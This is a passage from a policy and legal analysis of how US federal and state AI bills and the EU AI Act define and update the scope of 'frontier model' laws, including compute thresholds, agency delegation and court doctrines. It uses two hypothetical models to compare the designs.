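Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, strongly supports the bill but wants Congress to let the Under Secretary adjust the compute threshold in either direction. He would prefer to add a second way to qualify, a high enough score on any of several benchmarks that the Department of Commerce would choose and update. That would cover Model A, as long as one of the benchmarks measured hacking. King also objects to requiring a company to meet both the revenue and the spending test to count as "very large". A laboratory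 that spends $12 billion before selling anything would escape the strictest tier, and a power to raise the numbers could not fix that.

States would have little room to fill the gaps. According to the official summary, the bill would stop them from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk. The summary cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. California probably could not then lower its own threshold with a bill like AB 1.

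### Recommendations and congressional approval

Seven weeks before they introduced the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan proposed giving agencies no power over the definition. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), wrote a threshold of 10^26 operations into the statute, along with revenue tests of $50 million for a frontier developer and $500 million for a large one. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which develops tests for advanced models within the Department of Commerce, would recommend updates to Congress every year from January 2028. California's SB 53 takes a similar approach. An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), also fixed 10^26 in the statute and required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend any changes, based on what models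 could do, at least every two years.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, gives the Secretary of Energy a power between making a recommendation and making a rule. The Secretary may propose a new definition to replace the one based on 10^26 operations, but it has no effect until "a joint resolution approving the rule is enacted into law". The Secretary could propose to cover Model A because of its hacking ability, but both chambers would have to pass the resolution and the president would have to sign it, as with any bill.

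How much legislative review limits an agency depends on what happens when legislators do nothing, as they often do. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the old definition stays, so it will seldom change. If the agency's new definition instead took effect unless legislators voted it down, as most federal rules do today, the agency would usually get the definition it wants.

One advantage of approval over an ordinary amendment is that the agency has already written the text. Legislators vote on a single definition with the reasons attached, so a dispute over some other part of AI policy is less likely to delay it. To benefit much from this, Congress would need to commit to a prompt vote, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't do.

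### Delegating duties without delegating scope

A legislature can decide which companies a law covers and still give an agency great power over what those companies must do. California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026, does this. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill itself defines a "very large frontier developer" as one that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year.

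From April 2027, the bill would let these developers use only a certain share of their computing power for frontier research. After they finish changing a model, they would also have to wait for a certain period before using it to speed up that research. Legislators have not yet specified the share or the period. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of AI progress in other ways, or require developers to use a minimum amount of computing power for safety.

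The Office could not add companies to the list, but a new limit on research could burden a company already on it far more than any change to a definition that triggers only a disclosure duty. A company just below the $1 billion line can ignore whatever the Office decides until its spending grows or legislators change the test. For anyone who worries about unelected officials making value judgments, the power to limit research is probably a greater concern than the power to update a compute threshold.

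A fixed scope can also undermine delegated duties. Lifland and his co-authors, who support SB 27 and have advised one of the groups sponsoring it, object that the bill's two limits cover only models above 10^25 operations. They think a newly trained model below that line may already be better than the older, larger models a company could use after waiting several months. If so, a company could do its research with small models and barely slow down. They recommend removing or revising this exemption. The Office might be able to close the gap by setting a new limit, but only for companies that already meet the definition.

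Some of the discretion goes to the companies. SB 27 lets each developer choose how to measure its operations, and Lifland and colleagues expect some developers to exploit this. SB 1047 would have relied on the developer's reasonable estimate of training cost.

The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act would likewise have more power over duties than over scope. The Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, but would write the minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, review them every year and make them as strict as seemed necessary. This power can partly replace control of the definition, since an official who can lighten duties can spare Model B's developer most of the burden of being covered, but it can't impose any duties on Model A's developer.

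A bill can also cover more companies but require less of them. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The framework uses fixed numbers for now, but Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later if dangerous models come to need less compute. Anthropic's staff turned the framework into the federal draft that leaked in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that they went beyond their task. The compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, yet Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the draft much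 weaker than that act.

The designs treat Model A, the cheap model with the hacking ability, and Model B, the expensive one that has fallen behind, as follows:

| Design | What the agency may change | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | All the technical conditions | Out, but the agency could add it | In, but the agency could drop it |
| SB 1047, final text | The compute thresholds | Out, whatever the agency does | In, until the agency sets a threshold above 2 × 10^26 |
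| FRONTIER Act | The thresholds, upwards only | Out, whatever the agency does | In, until the agency sets a threshold above 2 × 10^26 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Nothing, unless Congress approves | Out, unless Congress approves a new definition | In, unless Congress approves a new definition |
| Great American AI Act draft | Nothing; it can only recommend | Out | In, if its developer's revenue exceeds $50 million |
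| SB 27 | Limits on covered developers | Out | In, but the limits apply only if its developer spends over $1 billion a year on frontier research |

Only the executive order would have let an agency cover Model A on its own authority.

### Surprise, overreach and lack of capacity

Legislators have reasons for their caution. Arnold and Bernardo identify three worries about letting an agency update a definition and suggest a remedy for each.

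The first is surprise. A company planning next year's training run wants to know which rules will apply to it, and a sudden change could upset its plans. Arnold and Bernardo recommend reviews at regular intervals, with set procedures and timelines. The FRONTIER Act does this with its two-year reviews and 180-day delay, but predictability takes time. Suppose Congress let the threshold fall as well as rise, the Under Secretary waited the full two years to review it, and notice and comment took another year. With the delay, three and a half years would pass between one threshold and the next. At sixfold gains a year,

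6^3.5 ≈ 530

so the threshold could be about 530 times too high, for a law that aims to keep covering the same abilities, before the new one took effect. Arnold and Bernardo would also let the agency act between reviews when necessary, which gives up some predictability for speed.

The second worry is overreach, such as an agency using a law about extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots, or increasing the number of covered models by several orders of magnitude. The remedy is to restrict the agency's options, for instance with a clause stating the law's purpose. One of their sample clauses requires the regulator to exclude models that it "confidently believes pose little or no material risk". An agency could then drop Model B once it had good evidence that the risk was low, and keep a model whose risks were still uncertain. This clause guards against overreach better than a ban on lowering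 the threshold, because it restricts the agency according to risk rather than the direction of the change.

Third, the agency may not know enough to do the job. Arnold and Bernardo propose choosing a competent agency and giving it money, data and access to experts. SB 1047 would have required a nine-member board to approve the agency's regulations, with seats for specialists in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. The Great American AI Act draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it hire technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules. Critics doubt that the FRONTIER Act does enough here; one LessWrong post is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

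Of the three, lack of capacity seems the hardest to fix by changing the wording of the statute. A legislature can quickly write a deadline or a purpose clause, but an agency may need years to recruit people who can tell whether a developer's account of its training run is plausible.

### Defaults, ranges and expiry dates

Legislators can also limit an agency's discretion with numbers and dates. For example, they can set a default threshold that applies until the agency acts, like the placeholder in Biden's executive order. Without a default, a slow agency or a lawsuit could leave a law that covers nobody, but anyone who prefers the default benefits from delay. If the default is 10^26 operations and the agency is considering 10^25, a company just under 10^26 stays outside the law for each extra month of public comment.

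A statute could set a default that changes over time, such as a compute threshold that halves every year unless the agency decides otherwise and gives reasons. A threshold of 10^26 would fall to 10^25 in a little over three years. That is much slower than the estimated efficiency gains, but companies that wanted a higher threshold would have to argue for it instead of waiting.

A bounded range sets the highest and lowest values the agency may choose. The FRONTIER Act sets a floor of 10^26 but no ceiling. If legislators instead allowed anything between 10^24 and 10^27, the agency could cover Model A by choosing 10^24 or exclude Model B by choosing 10^27. To do both, it would also need the power to exempt models that tests had shown to be harmless. A range can also become outdated. If the compute needed for the same abilities fell sixfold each year, an agency trying to keep covering those abilities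 would go from 10^26 to 10^24 in about two and a half years, and then it would have to go back to the legislature.

Legislators can also limit how much an agency may change the threshold at once. If the limit were a factor of ten a year, the agency could keep pace with sixfold annual gains, and companies would not face a sudden thousandfold cut in the threshold.

A sunset date ends a power or a law unless legislators renew it. If only the agency's power to update the definition lapses, its last definition stays in force and slowly goes out of date. If the law itself lapses, it no longer binds any company, so its opponents can end it just by preventing a vote on renewal. In the Great American AI Act draft, both the transparency duties and the power to make rules about them would end after three years. CAISI's legal basis would end then too, after perhaps two or three sets of recommendations.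 The testing programme in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would last seven years.

A sunset clause is a fairly good way to make legislators reconsider how much power an agency should have, but it does little to keep a definition current, because one can become badly outdated well before three years are up.

### Should CAISI write the definition?

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado proposes a much wider delegation. Congress would direct CAISI to consult the private sector, write a definition based on capabilities, and update it regularly. Maldonado's reason is that compute thresholds cover some models they shouldn't and miss others they should cover. A good capability test would cover Model A and probably exempt Model B.

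Maldonado wants the frontier category to stay small and also to include the models whose abilities create exceptional risk. Those aims conflict as training gets cheaper. Congress would need to say which comes first, or CAISI would make that value judgment.

King points out that CAISI also has no power to regulate, and would have it supply respected testing methods while other officials make the decisions. That seems sensible, because companies may be less willing to cooperate with a testing body that also decides who bears legal duties. Under this arrangement, CAISI would recommend tests and pass marks, and the Under Secretary would adopt them through notice and comment.

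The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, including evaluations for severe risks, rely on methods that "do not yet exist". This gap in testing is probably smaller for hacking, which the National Security Agency already tests under President Trump's order, than for something like a model's tendency to escape control. Congress could start with the abilities that officials know how to measure and let CAISI add others, keeping a compute threshold as the default in the meantime.

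CAISI would still need access to the models. Model A's developer would have no duty to submit it for testing until the definition covered it, which could not happen until somebody had tested it. CAISI could test models already on sale, as any customer can, but that would be too late for duties that apply before release. One solution is to make developers register any model above a low compute threshold, such as 10^24 operations, and let CAISI test the ones that look worrying. A training run of that size costs about $1.4 million at the price used for Models A and B, so registration would have to be very simple.

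Congress would also have to let CAISI use what it learns. The Great American AI Act draft would bar all government bodies from using information a company gives CAISI to regulate the activity that information describes. This protection encourages companies to be open, but it could prevent CAISI from using a developer's own test results to bring its model under the law.

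## What US courts and procedures allow

A company newly regulated under an agency's definition has good reason to sue, and it may argue that the agency had no power to write the definition. Federal judges have three doctrines for such cases, which concern who decides what an unclear statute means, how much power Congress may delegate, and how clearly Congress must authorize agency action when the stakes are large. None of these problems arises when Congress writes a numerical threshold into the statute itself.

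### Unclear statutes

For forty years federal courts followed a rule called Chevron deference, after a 1984 case. If a statute was ambiguous and the agency's reading was reasonable, judges had to accept that reading even if they preferred another. The Supreme Court ended the rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

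*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute about small electric motors. A federal law lets the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for them, but the law's definition of "small electric motor" is too loose to settle every case. In 2010 the department issued a rule covering motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to be "small". In 2011 the court sided with the department because it found the statute unclear about motors between 1 and 3 horsepower and the department's reading reasonable.

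Today the department could still argue that Congress, by telling it to set standards, implicitly let it define the term. If the judges disagreed, they would compare the department's definition with the manufacturers' and pick whichever fits the statute better.

Suppose Congress passed the clause from the May 2024 version of SB 1047, which covered any model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and told an agency to enforce it without saying who sets the threshold. In 2027 the agency assumes that efficiency has improved sixfold a year and announces a threshold of 5 × 10^23 operations. A developer whose model was trained with 10^24 operations replies that efficiency improved only threefold a year, so the threshold should be near 4 × 10^24 and the law should not cover its model. Under Chevron, the agency had a good chance of persuading a court that Congress had left this gap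 for it to fill. Now a judge may decide that Congress did not give the agency that power, and would then have to choose between the two sides' experts.

Congress can avoid this by granting the power explicitly. The majority in Loper Bright, in a passage that the Cato Institute quotes, accepted that some statutes "expressly delegate" the power to define a term and that others let an agency "fill up the details". Congress has made such grants before. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) point out in *Defining “Frontier AI”* that the federal pesticide law defines "pest" to include any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) declares to be one.

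Loper Bright also makes it harder for an agency to update a definition by reinterpreting the statute. The law professor Abbe Gluck notes that under Chevron, a statute's meaning could change from one administration to the next. Judges now look for a single best reading. This makes the law more predictable for a company planning a training run, but an agency that wants to change the threshold needs statutory power to do so.

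Courts can also strike down old rules. In October 2026 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, reported that a federal appeals court had refused to defer to the Federal Reserve and struck down its 21-cent cap on card swipe fees, a rule from the Chevron era. An earlier Supreme Court decision in the same dispute gives a company six years to sue from the time a rule first injures it, however old the rule is. An AI company founded in 2034 could therefore challenge a definition that an agency adopted in 2027.

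### How much power Congress can give away

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from passing that power on. Congress may let an agency carry out a law if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This test is easy to meet; the Supreme Court once accepted an instruction to regulate in a way that would be "generally fair and equitable" and serve the purposes of the act. The Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according to *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*.

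Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter test in his 2019 dissent in Gundy v. United States. Like the frontier-model problem, the case was about whom a law covered. Congress had required sex offenders to register and had let the Attorney General decide how the requirement applied to people convicted before the law existed. Gorsuch wrote that Congress must make "all the relevant policy decisions" and leave agencies only the details, though it may let a law's application depend on facts that officials find. He objected in particular to letting the chief prosecutor decide whom the law reached. Critics could have raised the same objection to the power that California's legislators nearly gave the state's Attorney General in SB 53.

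A statute directing an agency to define "the most advanced and dangerous models" would probably fail Gorsuch's test. A statute covering any model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon would be much more likely to pass, because Congress would have made the rule and the agency would only have to find out which models it covers. A power to choose between 10^26 and 10^25 operations falls between these cases. It looks like a power to fill in a detail if Congress has already said which aim the number serves, but otherwise it looks like a power to make policy.

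The Supreme Court could have adopted a stricter test in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where the challengers asked it to abandon the intelligible-principle test, the Yale Journal on Regulation reported. The case concerned money that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects from telecommunications companies to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The statute sets no rate or cap and requires only that the amount be "sufficient". The Court upheld the statute by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power, and that it had done so in this statute.

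Much of her opinion would help an agency that has to keep a definition current. The statute describes the subsidised services as an "evolving level" that the FCC re-establishes periodically as technology advances. The challengers said this let the FCC redefine the programme as it liked. The majority answered that the services change but the conditions stay fixed, since anything the FCC subsidises must still be essential, affordable and widely used. Congress could treat frontier models the same way by fixing the kind of danger and letting the test for it change. The FCC also recalculates the percentage of revenue that companies pay every quarter, dividing the fund's projected expenses by the companies' projected revenue, which gave 25.2% in early 2022. If that is constitutional, a compute threshold that an agency recalculates every quarter by a known method probably is too.

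The majority also refused to treat a numerical limit as a substitute for guidance. Kagan pointed out that the challengers' theory would allow Congress to let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, because that limit is a number, but would not allow a tight limit expressed in words. A statute that let an agency pick any threshold between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, without guidance on how to choose, would have a similar weakness.

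The more power Congress gives an agency, the more guidance it must provide. The Supreme Court requires more guidance for agency actions that "affect the entire national economy" than for narrow technical matters, such as defining a "country elevator", a type of grain store. Defining "frontier AI model" is closer to a narrow technical matter if the definition only determines which companies must publish a safety plan. A court would expect more guidance if the definition determined who needs a licence to release a model.

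An agency may also rely on outside experts. A private non-profit company prepares the FCC's projections, and the majority allowed this because the FCC can revise them. So an agency could use tests written by an organisation such as METR, as long as the agency made the final decision. But Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that a federal regulation can adopt an outside standard only in a specified version, so each new version of a test would need a new rule. Congress can adopt future versions by statute, as it did when it defined "drug" by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia.

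### Decisions too big for vague words

Under the major questions doctrine, judges require "clear congressional authorization" before they read a statute as giving an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used the name in West Virginia v. EPA in 2022, when it struck down a rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. The doctrine affects only how judges interpret a statute, so Congress can satisfy it by granting the power explicitly.

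The Institute for Law & AI imagines a statute that requires licences for frontier models and lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, set and regularly update the "technical conditions" that define them. The bureau uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test when developers find a way to build highly capable systems with little compute. A court that leaned towards deregulation might say that Congress never clearly approved a wider licensing scheme based on less objective criteria. The bureau would then be unable to cover Model A, which is cheap to build but has a dangerous hacking ability, even though it was given flexible power to cover such models.

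Most of the year's Claude models fall below 10^26 operations, so this situation no longer looks ten years away. The bureau would struggle partly because its capability test would be new after a decade of counting operations. An agency with the power to use both measures would be wise to do so from the start, even if the capability test covered few models at first.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) made the future of the major questions doctrine less certain. President Trump had used a 1977 emergency law, which lets the president "regulate" imports, to impose tariffs that raised more than $200 billion. Six Justices held that the law did not authorise the tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the doctrine, noting that no previous president had used the law for tariffs in half a century, but only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined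 that part of his opinion. Kagan and two others reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

The law professor Ronald Levin concludes in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the doctrine now looks weaker. Nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests that he would have decided differently without it, and Barrett now treats it as ordinary interpretation. Levin's conclusion is fair, but the three dissenters, Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh, were all in the West Virginia majority. They dissented in a case about foreign affairs, where they think the president's authority is broad, and they could well apply the doctrine to a domestic agency that licenses AI companies.

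A president who wanted to regulate frontier models under an old statute would have trouble with either approach. President Biden based his reporting requirements for developers on the Defense Production Act of 1950, and no court ruled on whether the Act authorized them. President Trump's current order largely avoids the problem because developers take part voluntarily.

### Agencies and the president

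A second decision in 2026 changed who controls an agency's definition. President Trump had fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the law allowed a president to remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held, again by six votes to three, that this protection was unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the decision probably covers any commission that issues binding rules about private conduct. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve's governors the same day, citing the Federal Reserve's distinct history.

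The decision makes little difference to the FRONTIER Act, which gives the power over thresholds to the Commerce Department, which the president already controls. But Congress probably can't now create an expert AI commission that sets the definition independently of the White House. Presidential control helps a definition's legitimacy because voters who dislike it know whom to blame, but the definition may also change more often for political reasons. Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, warns in The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* of larger policy swings between administrations.

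Gorsuch agreed with the result in Slaughter but wrote separately about its consequences. He argued that Congress gave agencies broad powers partly because it thought they would be independent, and that now "the pen ultimately rests in the President's hand". Taking a power back is also harder than granting it. Congress can delegate the definition by simple majorities, at least 218 votes in a full House and 51 in the Senate. If it later wants the power back and the president vetoes the bill, it needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. This is a strong argument for a sunset clause on the agency's power, because a power that expires on a set date returns to Congress without a veto override.

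Gorsuch wants the Court to respond by enforcing the nondelegation and major questions doctrines more strictly. Only Thomas and Alito joined his dissent in the FCC case, so he needs two more votes. The argument from presidential control is new and could win them.

Congress can still limit a president's influence through Senate confirmation, minimum attendance rules and supermajority votes, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a five-member board with three members from the president's party needed four votes to change a definition, at least one member from outside that party would have to agree. Firing that member would not help the president, because the board would then lack the votes to act. However, the board could also deadlock and leave an outdated threshold in place.

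### State laws, state tests

These federal doctrines have limited relevance to the frontier laws now in force, which are state laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois. Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* made this point about SB 1047 when Chevron was overruled, since Chevron concerned federal agencies and federal statutes. State courts decide how much a state legislature may delegate under the state's own constitution.

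In California's leading case, Kugler v. Yocum (1968), a proposed ordinance would have guaranteed firefighters in the city of Alhambra at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid theirs. Opponents said this handed Alhambra's lawmaking to other governments, but the California Supreme Court disagreed. It held that legislators must settle the truly fundamental issues and make sure there are safeguards against abuse, and that the ordinance would do both. The ordinance itself settled that pay should match the neighbours', and the safeguard was that Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay.

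The Attorney General's power in the July 2025 version of SB 53 would probably have passed this test, because legislators had decided to cover well-resourced developers at the frontier and the Attorney General would have had to follow the state's rulemaking procedure. Kugler also gives some support to a threshold that moves with an outside measure, such as a tenth of the largest training run to date. A developer could raise that threshold by training a bigger model, but it would be very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to exempt its rivals.

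New York's courts are warier. In Boreali v. Axelrod (1987), the state's highest court struck down a ban on smoking in many indoor public places. The Public Health Council had issued it under a general power to protect public health. Four things counted against the council:

- It had weighed health against economic and social concerns, exempting bars and small restaurants, for example.
- It had written a whole policy without legislative guidance, instead of filling in details.
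- Legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the same subject.
- The rules had not drawn on any special expertise in health.

The new office for New York's RAISE Act would probably pass this test if it ruled on whether to count artificial training text, because that is a technical question about a number legislators chose. But if it excluded such text only for start-ups, to save them money, the exemption would look a lot like the one for small restaurants. The office's case would be even weaker if legislators had just rejected a bill on the point.

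Under Boreali, a New York agency would have difficulty setting the threshold itself, because choosing between 10^26 and 10^25 means weighing safety against cost, and the legislature would need to say how to weigh them. Under Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co. (1977), Illinois courts ask whether the legislature has identified the people and activities potentially subject to regulation, the harm to prevent and the general means available to prevent it. A statute could meet the first requirement by naming foundation-model developers as the group that could be regulated and letting an agency choose among them.

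### How long a rule takes

Even a definition that no court would strike down may take years to write. Van Arsdale and Frazier collected agencies' estimates of how long a federal rule takes, which range from six months to more than four years. The Transportation Department puts its average at 1.5 years and the Food and Drug Administration at 3.5. At sixfold efficiency gains a year, the right threshold falls by a factor of

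6^0.5 ≈ 2.4 in six months

6^1.5 ≈ 15 in a year and a half

A small change to an existing definition should be quicker than a new rule. But an agency working at the Transportation Department's average pace would publish a threshold about fifteen times too high if it used the figures it had when it started.

The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs typically takes several months to review a significant rule. It checks the agency's analysis of costs and benefits and consults other agencies. Since 2025 President Trump has required independent agencies, which were formerly exempt, to submit their rules too. Dudley, who once ran the office, thinks the second opinion improves those rules. The office can waive its review, and Congress can waive it by statute.

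An agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The Bureau of Industry and Security used this exception in October 2023 to waive the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China. In a closer parallel to a moving threshold, an agency relied on the exception for decades to issue weekly limits on the sale of certain crops, because it could not predict markets and weather a month ahead. But a judge may not accept the speed of AI development as a reason to skip public comment every time, especially if the agency has known about the problem for years.

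Having Congress change the procedure would be safer. Congress can authorise interim final rules, which take effect before the public comments on them, or set a deadline. A deadline alone doesn't excuse an agency from notice and comment, though one too short to allow for it might.

Caputo (2026) calls the underlying problem a "capability-accountability trap". Governing complex technology requires expert agencies, but their expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, Congress and the public to follow. Legal requirements for records, reasons and openness were meant to address this, but Caputo argues that they have accumulated and made government both less effective and harder to understand.

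### Democratic control or rule by judges

Supporters say the stricter doctrines protect democratic control. Gorsuch argues in Slaughter that policymaking, even by technical experts, almost always involves "tradeoffs between competing values", which he would leave to elected legislators. He also doubts that the experts were ever neutral. William Humphrey, the commissioner whose firing led to the 1935 precedent that Slaughter overruled, seems to have owed his FTC seat more to party loyalty than to expertise.

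Kagan thinks the doctrines move power to judges instead. Her dissent in Loper Bright warned that courts would "play a commanding role" in matters such as which rules constrain the development of AI. In West Virginia, she argued that Congress wrote the Clean Air Act broadly on purpose because it knew new science would soon make a rigid law obsolete. Amon (2024), in *The End of Chevron Deference Risks Stifling AI Regulation*, also worries that courts will have to analyse highly technical details. The Institute for Law & AI thinks Kagan probably overstates Loper Bright's effect on AI, since Congress can still expressly grant the power to define a term.

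The electric motor dispute supports Kagan. If a judge has to choose between 1 horsepower and 3, or between 5 × 10^23 operations and 4 × 10^24, an unelected person with no technical staff makes the decision, and nobody will revisit it next year. Congress is free to amend the statute, as supporters can reply, but it seldom does, so the old threshold usually stays when a court strikes down an update.

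Her argument is strongest for old statutes, whose drafters could not have known what later courts would require. Congress has not yet passed a frontier-model law. If it wants an agency to have a broad power, it can say so in the statute. Members will then have to vote for wording that everyone can see, which makes them more accountable and takes little extra work if the drafters know the doctrines.

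### Wording that would survive

A federal statute might divide the work like this. The wording is invented.

1. "This Act covers models that could substantially help a person cause mass deaths or disable essential services. If this aim conflicts with keeping the number of covered developers small, this aim prevails."
2. "The Secretary shall define 'frontier model' by regulation and may revise the definition. Until the Secretary does so, the term means a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations."
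3. "The Secretary may use training compute, tests of capability or any other measure, including one unknown when Congress passed this Act, and may thereby extend every duty in this Act to new kinds of model and developer, whatever the economic effect."
4. "The Secretary shall exclude models that the evidence shows pose little risk of these harms."
5. "The Secretary shall review the definition every six months. Notwithstanding the Administrative Procedure Act, a revision may take effect on publication. The Secretary shall then accept comments for 60 days and answer them within 60 more."
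6. "The power to revise the definition ends after five years. The last definition then remains in force."

Clause 2 addresses Loper Bright by expressly granting the Secretary the power to define "frontier AI model". A judge would then review whether the Secretary had stayed within that grant and given good reasons, instead of the judge choosing a definition.

Clause 3 addresses the major questions doctrine by showing a court that Congress foresaw a switch from compute to capability and accepted the consequences. The bureau in the Institute's hypothetical would probably have won with it. But on its own, clause 3 would make a nondelegation challenge easier because it gives the Secretary so much freedom. Clauses 1 and 4 limit that freedom by stating a policy and a boundary, which is what the majority asked for in the FCC case. They might not satisfy Gorsuch, who could say that "substantially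 help" leaves the main decision to the Secretary. A more cautious drafter would list particular abilities in clause 1, such as taking control of a power grid's computers without human help, and leave the Secretary to find which models have them, but the law would then miss any danger that nobody had thought to list.

Clause 5 names the Administrative Procedure Act because later statutes can override that act only expressly. If gains are sixfold a year, the six-month review, with immediate effect, would keep the threshold within a factor of about 2.4 of the right level, provided the agency has its evidence ready. Under Clause 6, Congress would not have to overcome a veto if it disliked how a president had used the power.

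California could adopt most of this wording with little legal risk. New York's legislators would need to specify how much weight the agency should give to compliance costs, and they should write any exemption for small companies themselves.

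## The European Union: a definition the Commission can amend

The European Union's AI Act already defines the most advanced models in a way that divides the work roughly like this. It describes them in words and adds a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, can change. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, can each block a change.

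### How a model enters the category

The Act's nearest equivalent to "frontier model" is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Developers of such models must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model enters the category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

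Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the best models improve, and the European Commission confirms in its July 2025 guidelines that it is not a fixed level of ability. Read literally, the definition would cover only the best model and any that equal it. The Commission reads it as covering models "amongst" the most advanced, so someone still has to decide how close to the best model another model must be to qualify.

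Whether a model has high-impact capabilities is hard to judge, especially before training, so the Act presumes that it does if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that crossing this threshold is sufficient but not necessary. By contrast, the placeholder in President Biden's order excluded general-purpose models below 10^26 operations.

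A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run and to keep counting afterwards, because it treats anything the developer later does to the model as part of the same model. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, releases it, and then uses another 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 crosses the threshold, so the company has to notify the Commission even if it sells the improved version under a new name.

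Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the developer can argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission's guidelines require arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. Benchmark results are the obvious evidence, including forecast results for a model still in training. Safeguards don't count, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must show the developer a draft decision and hear its reply.

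The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. These include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, test results, and the number of users. Under the Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission makes an "overall assessment", so no single criterion is decisive. Six months after a designation, a developer with new reasons may ask the Commission to reconsider.

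### Models A and B in Europe

Model A, which has the dangerous hacking ability, took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, half the threshold. It matches the best public models at hacking, but the Act doesn't specify whether a model must match them generally or in only one dangerous field to have high-impact capabilities. If one field is enough, Model A already qualifies. Its developer still wouldn't have to notify anyone, because under the guidelines only the compute threshold and a related test for modified models currently trigger that duty.

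In practice, Model A would be covered only if the Commission designated it. Under the annex's criteria, its excellent test results in one field favor designation, while its modest parameter count and compute weigh against it. The Commission could reasonably designate the model, which none of the American state laws would allow an agency to do.

The Commission would first have to find Model A, and the Act helps a little with this. Developers of ordinary general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. But the Act exempts developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters. The AI Office might therefore have no documentation to request if Model A's developer posted the parameters online, which is also when the model would be most dangerous.

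Model B, now outdated, took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, twenty times the threshold. It was impressive when it came out, so a rebuttal would probably have failed. It is now far behind the most advanced models, but a developer presents its arguments with its notification, and only developers of designated models have the right to ask for reassessment. The Act therefore gives Model B's developer no explicit way to get the classification removed. A company that trained an equally capable model today could try to rebut the presumption immediately, although the Commission would count the size of the training run against it.

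### The delegated act and its checks

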